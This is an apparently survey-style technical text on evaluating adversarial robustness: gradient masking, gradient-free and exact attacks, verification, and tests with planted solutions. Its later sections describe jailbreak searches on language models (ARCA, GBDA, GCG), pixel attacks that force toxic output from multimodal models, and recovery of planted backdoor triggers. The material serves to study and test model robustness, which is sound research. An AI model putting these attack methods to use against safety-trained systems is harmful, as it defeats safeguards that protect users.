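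PixelDefend tries to remove an attacker's changes by adjusting the image, pixel by pixel, towards images that a generative model rates as likely. The gradient through this long process is a product of many factors. Over 100 steps, a factor of 0.9 per step would shrink it to less than 0.003% of its original size, while a factor of 1.1 would increase it almost 14,000-fold. Athalye and colleagues again used BPDA, which avoids computing gradients through the whole process.

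### Searching without gradients

A gradient-free attack can check whether masked failures exist without anyone having to repair the gradient first. The method that Uesato and colleagues used is called simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation (SPSA). It estimates slopes from the model's outputs:

1. Choose a random direction v, with +1 or −1 for each pixel.
2. Measure the loss after moving every pixel by δ in that direction, and again after moving every pixel by δ the opposite way.
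3. Divide the difference between the two losses by 2δ, and multiply the result by v.
4. Average these estimates over n random directions.
5. Take a step along the average, return to the allowed set and repeat.

$$g = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{L(x+\delta v_i)-L(x-\delta v_i)}{2\delta}\,v_i$$

Suppose two pixels have slopes of 3 and 1. The direction (+1, +1) gives a difference of 4 per unit and the estimate (4, 4). The direction (+1, −1) gives a difference of 2 and the estimate (2, −2). Their average is (3, 1), which matches the true slopes. With thousands of pixels, a few directions give a noisy estimate, which is why Uesato and colleagues describe gradient-free searches as orders of magnitude less efficient than gradient attacks.

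SPSA can detect changes that a true gradient misses because δ isn't infinitely small. In the rounding example, with a δ of 3, SPSA compares the losses at 107 and 101. Rounding turns these inputs into 110 and 100 before they reach the network, so the losses can differ even though the slope at 104 is zero.

Uesato and colleagues tested JPEG compression as a defence on ImageNet, allowing each pixel value to change by at most 2 on a scale from 0 to 255. Images made to fool the unprotected model reduced the protected model's accuracy to 15%, and SPSA reduced it to 0%. Uesato and colleagues also reduced the accuracy of their version of PixelDefend from 75% to 10%. Athalye and colleagues reached a similar 9% with a completely different attack, which is good evidence that the failures had been there all along.

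Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, introduced a search that doesn't estimate slopes at all. When the attacker may change each pixel by up to ε, it works as follows:

1. Add vertical stripes one pixel wide to the image, randomly raising or lowering each colour by ε.
2. Choose a square at a random position. The squares start large and shrink on a fixed schedule.
3. Inside the square, set each colour to ε above or ε below the original image, choosing at random.
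4. Run the model, and keep the change if the correct class's lead over the next-best class gets smaller. Otherwise undo it.
5. Stop when the model errs or the permitted number of runs is used up.

Image networks typically apply small square filters across the picture, so a square patch can affect many whole filters at once. On an ordinary ImageNet model, the attack needed an average of 73 runs with square patches and 339 when it changed the same number of scattered pixels. On another ImageNet model, the median was one run, so the stripes alone caused an error on at least half the images where the attack succeeded.

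### When black-box search finds more

The largest gap between PGD and Square Attack that Andriushchenko and colleagues report is for the MNIST model that Mądry and colleagues trained. They limited the overall size of the change (the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes) to 2.5, instead of limiting the change to each pixel. The model's accuracy was 69.2% after one PGD run, 36.0% after 100 restarts, and 2.4% after a single run of Square Attack. A tester who used only PGD would have missed failures on at least a third of the images.

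A second MNIST model, trained to keep its logits small, had 70.6% accuracy under one PGD run and 2.6% under Square Attack. PGD reduced accuracy to 5.0%, but only with 10,000 restarts.

The k-winners-take-all (k-WTA) defence deliberately masks its gradients by keeping the k largest values in each layer and setting the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image can change which values are the largest, so the loss jumps up and down. Croce and Hein ran four attacks on an adversarially trained k-WTA model with 79.28% accuracy on unchanged images. Their best gradient attack reduced accuracy to 32.34%, while Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients, reduced it to 20.44%. FAB, which uses gradients to look for the smallest change that causes an error, found no failures beyond the model's mistakes on unchanged images.

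These attacks make up AutoAttack, the fixed set that Croce and Hein used on 49 published models. It contains FAB, Square Attack and two versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, one with cross-entropy and one with DLR. Croce and Hein combined the attacks because each can fail badly where another succeeds. The largest gap between each attack and the best single attack on the same model was 89 points for PGD with cross-entropy, 70 for Square Attack, 59 for FAB and just under 12 for PGD with DLR. The attacks also fail on different images. On the k-WTA model, the combined accuracy was 18.50%, so the gradient attacks found failures that Square Attack had missed on almost 2% of images.

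Square Attack was the best or joint best single attack on all nine MNIST models in that study. On 28 CIFAR-10 models tested with a limit on the change to each pixel, it was the best only on k-WTA, and the strongest gradient attack usually beat it by several points.

### Signs of masking

Athalye and colleagues list several results that should make a tester suspicious. One is a black-box attack that does better than a gradient attack, which Carlini and colleagues' rule also covers. The thermometer encoding paper reported such a result. Its gradient attack left the model with 80% accuracy, while images that had fooled a different model left it with 67%. Another is random sampling that finds failures a gradient search misses.

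More steps should help an attack, or at least do no harm. If a single large step works better than many small ones, the longer search is probably getting stuck. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) ran PGD on k-WTA for 400 steps instead of the 40 its designers had used. The loss fluctuated without reliably getting worse for the model, and the search seemed to find failures by chance.

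An attack with no limit on how much it can change an image should always succeed. Tramèr and colleagues noticed that one defence, which combines several networks using error-correcting codes, reportedly kept nearly 40% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with a limit of 0.5. At that limit, an attack can turn every image into the same grey square, so the true accuracy can't exceed 10%. The designers had presented the same results as evidence that the defence did not mask gradients. The attack had failed because of an unstable series of exponentials and logarithms at the end of the model. Tramèr and colleagues removed these operations and improved the attack in a few other ways, which reduced accuracy at a limit of 0.031 from the reported 57% to under 5%.

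*Keep It Real* (2025) uses a more direct check on a defence that compresses images. Replacing the defence's gradient with random noise made little difference to the attack, which suggests that the gradient contained almost no useful information.

The absence of these signs doesn't rule out masking. Black-box attacks struggle with randomised defences because a lucky random draw can make an ineffective change seem to help. Croce and Hein tested a randomised ensemble with 82.39% accuracy on unchanged images. Square Attack reduced accuracy only to 78.61%, even with its results averaged over 20 runs of the model, while PGD with averaged gradients reduced it to 48.81%. A tester reassured by the weak black-box result could miss any masking that remained.

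### Checking the attack automatically

Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, turned warning signs like these into six automatic checks. Two test for masking, one by checking whether the gradient is zero or unavailable and the other by checking whether the loss varies by 10% or more among points extremely close to the image. A third detects an attack that finds a failing input but returns a different one, a bug that PGD had in the four most widely used attack libraries. The other three test whether the loss was still improving when the search stopped, whether the input fooled only a stand-in for the model, and whether an unlimited attack fails. Pintor and colleagues associate the last check with poor local optima, which they treat separately from masking, although a zero gradient can also trigger that check.

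They then re-evaluated seven published defences on 100 images each. The table gives accuracy in per cent. "Auto-PGD" is the better of AutoAttack's two PGD versions, run without further repairs.

| Defence | Main fault in the original attack | Original | Auto-PGD | Repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation | Zero gradients | 95 | 0 | 1 |
| k-WTA | Noisy gradients | 67 | 28 | 9 |
| Random input transformations | Noisy gradients | 32 | 12 | 0 |
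| JPEG compression | No gradient, so it attacked a stand-in | 74 | 51 | 1 |
| Ensemble diversity | Too few steps | 48 | 0 | 0 |
| Turning a Weakness into a Strength | Tiny steps that never converged | 77 | 3 | 1 |
| Deep neural rejection | Search stopped early or got trapped | 75 | 2 | 3 |

Only the first four defences masked their gradients. The designers of the other three had run the search badly, and Auto-PGD, an attack that sets its own step size, corrected nearly all of the error. Auto-PGD did much less well against defences with noisy or missing gradients, which still kept between 12% and 51% accuracy. Attacks on those defences needed to average the gradients or use a smooth approximation of the defence.

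Pintor and colleagues also tested six newer models with better reputations. On each model, an attack with no limit on how much it could change the image still failed for at least two of the ten images they checked, and they concluded that the published evaluations were unreliable. They may be right, but they did not repair the attacks on these models, so their result doesn't show how many model failures within the normal limit the attacks had missed.

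### Whether gradient search is to blame

Tramèr and colleagues give the best reason to think that gradients themselves are not the problem. They re-examined 13 defences, almost all of which had already faced attacks designed for them, and reduced the accuracy of every one to substantially below the reported figure. Their attacks stayed as close as they could to ordinary gradient search with a suitable loss. They conclude that testers already had the necessary tools but used them badly.

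Some defences did not mask gradients. One compresses images with a Fourier-like transform, every step of which has a usable gradient. Its designers had tested it only on images made to fool an unprotected model. Tramèr and colleagues included the transform in the gradient calculation and needed to change a median of 14.8 pixels, compared with 15 for a model with no defence. Uesato and colleagues had a similar result with a neural network that removes noise from images. The protected model had 75% accuracy on images made to fool the unprotected one, but 0% on images made by running PGD on the whole system.

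The standard repairs often worked against masked defences too. ME-Net randomly deletes pixels and reconstructs the image. BPDA alone reduced its accuracy to 35%, and adding an average of the gradient over 40 random deletions at each step reduced it to 15%. For k-WTA, Tramèr and colleagues estimated the average slope around each image from 20,000 randomly altered copies. This reduced an adversarially trained model's accuracy from the reported 50.0% to 0.16%. Croce and Hein's AutoAttack left 18.50% accuracy on a similar model, though perhaps not the same one, so even AutoAttack may have missed a substantial share of the failures.

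These results show that gradient search can usually find the failures once someone understands what is hiding them. But Tramèr and colleagues found that no single strategy would have worked on all 13 defences, and they argue that nobody can automate this kind of adaptation. One defence had logits of about 0 for the top class and −200 for the rest, as in the example at the start of this section. Rescaling the logits reduced its accuracy under attack only from 24% to 18%, but a new loss based on how the defence chooses its label reduced it to under 0.5%. A tester who doesn't know that the gradient needs repair will report the higher figure, whether the method or its use is at fault.

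### Current practice

Most of these defences are now of historical interest, but AutoAttack is still widely used. It is the standard test for RobustBench, a public ranking of robust image classifiers, according to *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026). *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) also uses it, on 1,024 images per model. RobustBench has listed each model's accuracy under AutoAttack beside the lowest accuracy found by any known attack, according to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022). RobustBench also flags an evaluation as potentially flawed if Square Attack does better than the gradient attacks. Croce and Hein recommended AutoAttack only as a minimum test, and *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) warns that robustness results depend heavily on an attack's settings and implementation.

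Masking also appears in models whose designers never intended it. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) found zero gradients in networks that read marks on voting ballots, because their output probabilities were so close to 0 and 1 that the computer rounded them to exactly those values. The ordinary DLR loss needs a third class, which these networks don't have, but a modified version restored the gradient. Some kinds of adversarial training can cause masking too. *One-vs-the-Rest Loss to Focus on Important Samples in Adversarial Training* (2022) reports that methods that give more weight to important training images tend not to improve accuracy under SPSA, and attributes their apparent gains to masked gradients.

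*Auto-ART* (2026), a review of recent literature, cites evidence that TRADES, a well-established form of adversarial training, masks gradients under certain training settings. It also describes a dispute about defences that clean images with diffusion models, which many image generators use. Critics found that testers had overestimated the robustness of these defences by using flawed gradients and judging each image on a single random run.

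## Measuring what a search misses when the true answer is known

If a stronger attack finds failures that a weaker one missed, the difference is only a lower bound on what the weaker one missed, because both may have missed other failures. To calculate attack recall, the share of existing failures that a search finds, a tester needs the true number of failures or a bound on it. An exact solver can determine whether a given input has a failure, but only for networks that are small or easy to analyse. Full enumeration runs the model on every allowed input, so it works for any model but only for small sets of inputs. A tester can also build test cases that are certain to contain a failure, which is possible for larger models but proves only that there was a failure to find in those cases.

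### Turning a network into a mixed-integer problem

Many image classifiers alternate between linear steps, which multiply values by fixed weights and add them up, and rectified linear units (ReLUs), which leave positive numbers unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. If we fix which ReLUs pass their input through and which output zero, the whole network becomes a single linear function, and standard software can find its worst input exactly.

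Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, let the software choose the on-off pattern as well. Take a unit with input z and output y, where z can lie anywhere between a negative number l and a positive number u. They add a switch a, which must be 0 or 1, and four inequalities:

$$y \ge 0, \qquad y \ge z, \qquad y \le u\,a, \qquad y \le z - l(1-a).$$

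When a = 0, the first and third inequalities force y to be 0, and the second then requires z to be 0 or less. When a = 1, the second and fourth force y to equal z, and the first then requires z to be 0 or more. Together, the four inequalities reproduce the ReLU exactly. The limit on each pixel is also written as a pair of inequalities. The solver looks for an image that satisfies all of these constraints and gives a wrong class a higher score than the correct one. It either finds such an image, which is a model failure, or proves that none exists.

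With N switches there are 2^N patterns, so solvers use branch and bound. The solver fixes a few switches, lets the others take any value between 0 and 1, and calculates the lowest margin that could result. If that margin is positive, the solver can skip every pattern with those settings, because none of them contains a failure. Units that provably stay on or stay off throughout the allowed set don't need a switch. On one MNIST network with 4,804 units, Tjeng and colleagues could prove this for all but 121 units on average. For over 95% of images, the solver never had to branch.

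This encoding requires a piecewise linear network. *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2019) points out that branch and bound can also handle other networks, if one can derive suitable bounds for the units that aren't piecewise linear.

### How many failures PGD missed

The solver determined whether a successful attack existed for every test image on five MNIST networks. The table gives error rates in per cent. Its last column excludes images that the network misclassifies without any changes, since finding those takes no search.

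| Network | Limit per pixel | Error, unchanged | Error under PGD | True worst-case error | Share of failures PGD found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 0.1 | 1.89 | 4.11 | 4.38 | 89 |
| Fully connected | 0.1 | 4.02 | 9.03 | 9.74 | 88 |
| Convolutional | 0.2 | 4.23 | 9.54 | 10.68 | 82 |
| Convolutional | 0.3 | 11.40 | 22.70 | 25.79 | 79 |
| Convolutional | 0.4 | 26.13 | 39.22 | 48.98 | 57 |

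PGD overstated robust accuracy by less than one percentage point at a perturbation limit of 0.1, which hardly matters for most purposes, but by almost ten points at a limit of 0.4.

PGD mostly missed failures close to the limit on the size of the allowed change. It finds a failure only if following the gradient from its starting point leads to one. Tjeng and colleagues expected such starting points to be scarce when the nearest failure is only just within the limit. Consistent with this, PGD with a single random start nearly always succeeded when a small change was enough to cause a failure, but its success rate dropped sharply as the smallest failing change approached the limit. They warn that a network with most of its failures near the limit could appear robust when tested with PGD even if it isn't.

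The largest network tested had 107,496 units and classified CIFAR-10 images. PGD found an error of 76.52%, and the true figure lies between 77.29% and 77.60%, because the solver ran out of time on a few images. The network's training had made it easy to verify despite its size, but also much less accurate, and it misclassified 72.93% of unchanged images. An MNIST network with only 500 units, trained differently, was much harder to verify. PGD found an error of 11.51%, while the solver could only place the true figure between 14.36% and 30.81%. Solving time depended less on the number of units than on how many could switch between active and inactive, and on how many wrong classes the solver could rule out in advance.

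### How close gradient search came to the nearest failure

Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017), in *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, measured how much farther a gradient attack's adversarial examples were from the original images than the closest ones that exist. They took ten MNIST digits and tried to make the network classify each as each of the nine other digits, which gave 90 problems. Carlini and Wagner's gradient attack gave a starting solution for each problem. An exact solver called Reluplex then checked whether a smaller change would cause the same error, and the search continued until the smallest change was known to within 0.001. Although the network had fewer than 100 hidden units, the solver finished only 38 of the 90 problems. It finished 81 on an adversarially trained version.

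On that version, the largest change to any pixel averaged 0.211 for the gradient attack and 0.193 for the proven minimum. On the ordinary network, the averages were 0.042 and 0.038. The proven minimum improved on the attack by an average of just under 12% in both cases. Carlini and colleagues took this as support for Mądry and colleagues' conjecture about gradient attacks.

In many cases the smallest failing change was 30% or 40% smaller than the one the attack found, even though the average is reassuring. The gradients had led the attack away from the nearest failure and into a local optimum. Restarting it after random steps didn't help much, but restarting it after a small step towards the known answer did. Overestimating the smallest change can make a tester miss a failure when the limit is fixed. If the limit is 0.2, the smallest failing change is 0.193 and the attack's best is 0.211,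 the tester will record the image as robust.

### Failures that survive the strongest attacks

Exact solvers are slow, so it makes sense to save them for inputs that no other method can settle. In *A Branch and Bound Framework for Stronger Adversarial Attacks of ReLU Networks*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022) first ran AutoAttack and two strong versions of PGD, each with 1,000 steps and 500 restarts, on 10,000 images per network. They then removed every image that a verifier could prove safe. They compared a standard mixed-integer solver with their own program, BaB-Attack, on the remaining images, allowing each an hour per image.

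BaB-Attack searches over the on-off patterns of the units instead of over pixels. It fixes the states of several units at a time, calculates a bound for each combination, and searches further within the combinations with the lowest bounds. It also keeps a pool of images that almost fool the network, most of them from PGD. It can fix the units that have the same state across these images and leave the solver to set the others.

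The table shows the six networks that still had many unsettled images. The last column gives the lowest and highest possible recall of the standard attacks, in per cent. The lower figure is the recall if every unsettled image has a failure, and the upper figure is the recall if only the unsettled images that BaB-Attack broke have one.

| Network | Failures from standard attacks | Unsettled images | Broken by standard solver | Broken by BaB-Attack | Recall of standard attacks |
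|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST A | 1,576 | 47 | 20 | 20 | 97.1–98.7 |
| MNIST B | 2,271 | 616 | 20 | 32 | 78.7–98.6 |
| CIFAR-10 C | 1,664 | 151 | 3 | 3 | 91.7–99.8 |
| CIFAR-10 D | 1,643 | 265 | 1 | 1 | 86.1–99.9 |
| CIFAR-10 E | 2,069 | 914 | 3 | 6 | 69.4–99.7 |
| CIFAR-10 F | 4,207 | 1,207 | 9 | 26 | 77.7–99.4 |

BaB-Attack broke 88 of 3,200 unsettled images. On MNIST A, the standard attacks had clearly found almost all the failures. On the last two networks, they may have found almost all of them or missed a fifth or more, and nobody knows which. Searching longer over pixels helped little. Square Attack, given many more steps than usual, broke 4 unsettled images on MNIST A, 3 on MNIST B and none on the CIFAR-10 networks.

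BaB-Attack often takes minutes where a gradient attack takes seconds. Zhang and colleagues don't intend it for large vision models, which current verifiers can't handle.

### Trying every allowed text

One advantage of text over pixels for this purpose is that limiting the number of substitutions makes the allowed set finite. Huang, Stanforth and colleagues (2019), in *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation*, tested small networks that label film-review sentences as positive or negative. The attacker could mistype up to three letters in one experiment, each as one particular neighbouring key, and replace up to three words with synonyms in another.

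A sentence with n letters has

$$1 + n + \binom{n}{2} + \binom{n}{3}$$

versions with at most three typos. For n = 205, the largest case in the test set, this is 1,436,026. A fourth typo would raise it to about 73 million, and Huang and colleagues stopped at three.

They compared enumeration with HotFlip, an attack that uses gradients to choose which symbols to replace. The table gives accuracy in per cent. As before, the last column leaves out sentences that the model gets wrong even before any symbols are replaced.

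| Changes and training | Unchanged | HotFlip | Every version | Share of failures HotFlip found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typos, ordinary | 79.8 | 36.5 | 10.3 | 62 |
| Typos, adversarial | 79.0 | 74.9 | 25.8 | 8 |
| Typos, certified | 74.2 | 73.1 | 73.1 | 100 |
| Synonyms, ordinary | 84.8 | 71.3 | 69.8 | 90 |
| Synonyms, adversarial | 85.0 | 76.8 | 74.6 | 79 |
| Synonyms, certified | 81.7 | 77.2 | 76.5 | 87 |

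In the second row, adversarial training on HotFlip's own examples raised the model's true accuracy from 10.3% to 25.8%. But accuracy under HotFlip rose from 36.5% to 74.9%, because the training had mostly removed the failures that HotFlip could find. An attack that tests an ordinary model reasonably well can therefore be nearly useless for testing a model trained against it.

Some of the missed failures were simple. In one sentence of 26 letters, HotFlip missed a single typo in the word "seen" that changed the model's prediction from negative to positive. Trying each letter in turn would have taken 26 runs of the model.

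The gaps were much smaller for synonyms, where no sentence had more than 5,136 versions. Huang and colleagues associate the larger gaps with the larger set of allowed versions.

The "certified" models are trained with interval bound propagation, which bounds the model's outputs over all the allowed texts instead of checking each text. It draws a region around the texts' numerical representations, then calculates lower and upper bounds on each unit's value within that region. If a unit computes 2a − b, with a between 1 and 2 and b between 0 and 3, its value lies between −1 and 4, and a ReLU narrows this to between 0 and 4. The method carries these ranges through every layer and, like DeepG, certifies an input only if the correct label scores highest even in the least favourable case.

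This takes as much computation as two runs of the model, no matter how many substitutions the attacker may make. But the ranges ignore any connection between a and b, so they tend to become too wide as layers are added. On models trained to keep the ranges narrow, certification reached levels comparable to enumeration. On other models it failed for most sentences, even though enumeration showed that about 70% were safe from synonym changes on the ordinary model. All of these networks had only a few layers.

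### Tests with a solution known to exist

A language model is too large for exact solvers, and its prompts are too numerous to enumerate. A tester can still check the search by giving it a problem known to have a solution. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, did this for image classifiers. They replaced only a network's last layer, training the new one to separate slightly changed copies of an image from copies changed by the maximum amount allowed. The maximally changed copies count as failures, so any adequate attack should find one. The attacks used to evaluate 11 of 13 published defences succeeded less often than the required 95%. One attack found a failure in only 4% of cases. After Zimmermann and colleagues fixed a bug in it and increased the number of steps, it found one every time, and the defence's reported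 accuracy of 60.15% fell to 1% or less.

Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023), in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, applied the idea to language models after an ambiguous result. They had tried to make three models produce toxic phrases of one to three tokens by inserting up to 30 tokens into a harmless conversation. They used two attacks, ARCA and GBDA, that use gradients to help choose the tokens. With the tokens placed after the user's question, ARCA succeeded 84% of the time on GPT-2, which has no safety training, and 61% on LLaMA. On Vicuna, a version of LLaMA trained to avoid toxic output, ARCA succeeded 8% of the time and GBDA 1%. These low rates could mean that the training had made Vicuna robust, or that the attacks were too weak to find inputs that would work.

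To separate these explanations, they built tests for GPT-2 by brute force:

1. Take a piece of text from Wikipedia.
2. Put many different token sequences in front of it. Use every possible sequence, or a million random ones if there are too many.
3. Record the token that GPT-2 produces next each time.
4. Keep the text if the model almost always produces the same token but occasionally produces another. Make the rarest one the target.
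5. Ask the attack to find any sequence that makes GPT-2 produce the target.

GPT-2 nearly always produces "Obama" after the word "Barack", but it may close a square bracket instead if the earlier text has opened one. Carlini and colleagues chose targets with a frequency of one in a million. The targets are harmless, so the tests measure only whether the attack can steer the model to a rare output. They made eight sets of tests, varying the number of target tokens and letting the attacker control 2, 5, 10 or 20 tokens. They also tried giving the attacks more tokens than the brute-force solution had needed. The table gives the percentage of tests passed.

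| Tokens allowed, compared with the brute-force solution | Brute force | ARCA | GBDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same number | 100 | 11.1 | 3.1 |
| 2 times | 100 | 14.6 | 6.2 |
| 5 times | 100 | 25.8 | 8.8 |
| 10 times | 100 | 30.6 | 9.5 |

The tests include only cases that brute force had already solved, so its 100% score doesn't show that it is a good attack in general. The other two columns show that the gradient-guided attacks were weak. GPT-2 has 50,257 tokens, so there are about 2.5 billion two-token sequences, and a frequency of one in a million implies roughly 2,500 solutions. (The true number may be lower, because the rarest token in a sample is often there by luck.) ARCA usually found none of them, and mostly failed even with ten times as many tokens.

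This removes most of the reason for thinking that Vicuna was robust, though it doesn't show that Vicuna was vulnerable. Attacks that miss most of the known solutions on an easier model can be expected to fail on Vicuna whether or not it is vulnerable.

### Image inputs and continuous embeddings

Carlini and colleagues then attacked models that accept images as well as text, including Mini GPT-4 and LLaVA, which both use Vicuna as their language model. They started from random noise and ran PGD on the pixels for up to 500 steps, with almost no limit on how far the image could change. The attack produced the chosen toxic output every time. Small changes were enough, and LLaVA needed the smallest.

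The contrast with text comes partly from how the input reaches the model. A language model converts each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. In these systems, an image encoder produces similar lists, which the language model receives alongside the text embeddings. PGD can change the image's lists in small steps because pixels can vary almost continuously, whereas changing a token in the prompt replaces one fixed embedding with another.

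The image result therefore shows that some embeddings make the model produce toxic text, but not that any prompt produces them. If T is the set of embeddings that real prompts can produce, and E is the set of all embeddings, then T lies inside E and

$$\max_{e \in T} L(e) \le \max_{e \in E} L(e).$$

If a model has two tokens, with embeddings 0 and 1, and its loss is high only around 0.5, a search over all numbers would find the failure, but no text could cause it. Finding a failure in this larger set of inputs therefore doesn't show that text can cause one, but a proof that the larger set is safe also covers all the text in it. This is why Huang and colleagues could certify sentences using a region that contained many points corresponding to no sentence.

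Carlini and colleagues only conjectured that better text attacks would also succeed. Researchers can also measure the difference between an embedding and the nearest usable token. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) describes a program that reconstructs a prompt from a model's internal values. The program optimises a free embedding for each position, converts it to a real token only at the end, and uses the difference between the two as an error signal.

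### Newer attacks on known prompts

Skapars, Manino and colleagues (2025) set a stricter test in *GPT, But Backwards*. They gave a model a random prompt, recorded its score for every possible next token, and ran a search to recover the prompt from those scores. Different prompts should give different scores, so only the original prompt counts as correct. Their gradient search, SODA, represents each position in the prompt as a weighted blend of all tokens and adjusts the weights. At every step it also checks the real text formed by the highest-weighted tokens, so a blend that reproduces the scores doesn't count as a solution by itself.

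On TinyStories, a very small model, SODA recovered 79.5% of prompts of up to ten tokens, four times as many as the next-best method. The comparison included ARCA and the more recent GCG. The table shows how SODA's recall, in per cent, fell as prompts got longer.

| Model (parameters) | 1 token | 3 tokens | 5 tokens | 7 tokens | 10 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories (33 million) | 100.0 | 100.0 | 98.5 | 86.7 | 13.6 |
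| GPT-2 (85 million) | 99.9 | 99.3 | 93.7 | 29.4 | 0.2 |
| GPT-2 (1.5 billion) | 100.0 | 99.7 | 92.2 | 32.9 | 0.3 |
| Qwen-2.5 (0.5 billion) | 99.9 | 93.2 | 67.4 | 11.1 | 0.0 |
| Qwen-2.5 (3 billion) | 100.0 | 93.8 | 42.4 | 2.9 | 0.0 |

The two GPT-2 models differ greatly in size but give similar results, while Qwen, whose vocabulary is three times as large, is harder. Skapars and colleagues conclude that prompt length and vocabulary size matter more than the number of parameters. Recovery is near zero at ten tokens, but finding one exact prompt is much harder than finding any prompt that causes a failure. When SODA had only the model's output text, it recovered 16.7% of prompts of up to three tokens, compared with 94.1% when it had the scores. Some of its wrong answers may well have produced the right text.

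A search can find phrases that trigger a failure without finding the ones that were planted. In the Trojan Detection Challenge 2023, the organisers planted phrases in language models that made the models produce particular malicious outputs. Contestants knew the outputs and had to find the phrases. According to *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026), the best run of GCG produced the outputs with a 98.7% success rate, but its phrases scored 0.167 for similarity to the planted ones, compared with about 0.14 for random guesses. In *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models*, Maloyan, Verma and colleagues (2024) likewise found that recovering the planted triggers was much harder than finding others that worked.

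GCG showed that each malicious output was possible. By the first section's definition of recall, which requires only one failing input per case, it missed almost no cases. But an auditor who wanted to find and remove the planted phrase would have learned almost nothing about it from GCG's results.

### Whether recall on planted cases carries over

A search's recall on planted failures may be higher or lower than its recall on real ones. In Zimmermann and colleagues' experiments, four improved attacks failed the planted test but still broke the real defences, while two flawed evaluations passed it. In one of the flawed evaluations, the attack worked but used the model's predicted label instead of the correct one, so it sometimes corrected the model's mistakes. In the other, random search succeeded more than 75% of the time, so the test was too easy to reveal anything. Zimmermann and colleagues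 recommend always reporting random search's success rate alongside the attack's, and they treat passing the test as necessary but not sufficient.

The GPT-2 tests also differ from real jailbreaks in their target, which was one rare token rather than a harmful answer from a model trained to refuse. A search could be good at finding one and bad at finding the other. The tests also include only failures that brute force can find. If a jailbreak works for one token sequence in a trillion, a million random tries have about a one-in-a-million chance of finding it, so such cases will almost never enter the test set. An attack that finds every failure a million times more common could still miss them.

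## Discrete choices of tokens, pixels and table entries

ARCA and GBDA, the attacks that missed most of the known solutions in GPT-2, use gradients to choose tokens. A gradient describes the effect of tiny changes, but a replacement token's embedding may lie far from the old token's embedding.

### Estimating the effect of a swap

In a jailbreak, the attacker usually picks an opening phrase that agrees to the request. The loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model begins its answer with that phrase. The search therefore tries to lower the loss, whereas the image attacks tried to raise it. For a swap from a token with embedding e_old to one with embedding e_new, the standard estimate is

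$$L(e_{\text{new}}) - L(e_{\text{old}}) \approx g \cdot (e_{\text{new}} - e_{\text{old}}),$$

where g is the gradient of the loss at the old embedding. The dot means that the program multiplies matching entries of the two lists and adds up the results.

The gradient estimate is useful because it is fast. Llama 2, an open model from Meta, has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so an attacker who controls 20 tokens has about 640,000 possible single swaps. One backward pass gives g for all 20 positions, and simple arithmetic then estimates the loss for every swap. Computing the exact losses would take 640,000 runs of the model.

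The estimate is only reliable near the old token. Real embeddings have thousands of entries, but suppose that they have two, that the old token is at (0, 0), and that the loss at any point (x, y) is (x − 1)² + y². The loss at the old token is 1 and the gradient there is (−2, 0). Three replacements are available:

| Token | Embedding | Estimated change in loss | True change in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
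| A | (0.8, 0.2) | −1.6 | −0.92 |
| B | (3, 1) | −6.0 | +4.00 |
| C | (0.5, 0) | −1.0 | −0.75 |

The estimate ranks B first, although B is the only one of the three that raises the loss. The loss falls as x rises from 0 and reaches its minimum at x = 1, but B is far beyond that point.

B scores well partly because it is far away. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *TAO-Attack* that the dot product mixes the direction of a step with its length. Their attack first keeps the tokens whose directions are closest to downhill, then favours longer steps among them. If it kept two tokens here, it would keep C and A, then correctly favour A. This doesn't always help, since a token at (3, 0) lies exactly downhill and still raises the loss by 3.

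Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Faster-GCG*, measured how well the estimate ranks swaps in a real language model. They optimised a single token and regularly compared the estimated ranking of the top 64 candidates with their ranking by true loss. Agreement between the two rankings was 0.044, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. Penalising distant tokens raised agreement to 0.285.

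The 64 candidates were already the tokens that the gradient ranked highest in the whole vocabulary, and it could hardly put them in the right order. But the value of gradients in text attacks depends on whether those candidates were better, as a group, than 64 tokens picked at random, which this result doesn't settle.

### HotFlip, GBDA and PEZ

HotFlip, which Huang and colleagues compared with full enumeration, relies on its estimates without checking them. Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017) built it to attack a classifier that reads news stories letter by letter and sorts them by topic. It estimates the effect of every letter swap from one forward and one backward pass, makes the most promising swap, and computes a new gradient. It works on ten partly altered versions of the story in parallel to avoid depending on one early choice.

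When allowed to change a tenth of the letters, HotFlip fooled the ordinary classifier on 98.16% of stories and did much better than random letter changes. A long story can be altered in many ways that cause an error, so an attack allowed that many changes can succeed despite some bad swaps. Huang and colleagues allowed only three typos, so one bad swap used up a third of them, and HotFlip missed many failures.

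GBDA tries to avoid jumps altogether. Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers*, replace the choice of a token with a set of adjustable probabilities:

1. Give each position in the text a probability for every token in the vocabulary.
2. Add random noise to these probabilities, in a way that pushes each position towards a single token.
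3. Feed the model the average of all the token embeddings, weighted by the noisy probabilities.
4. Adjust the probabilities by gradient descent, with penalties for unnatural wording and changes of meaning.
5. At the end, draw real tokens from the probabilities and test them, repeating until the model errs or the permitted number of draws runs out.

The first four steps are smooth, so ordinary gradient descent works. The last step can cause problems when a position is split between two tokens, because the model has been given a blend that no real token produces. The noise in step 2 makes such splits less useful to the search but doesn't rule them out. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that a sample may fail to fool the model even when the optimisation has gone well.

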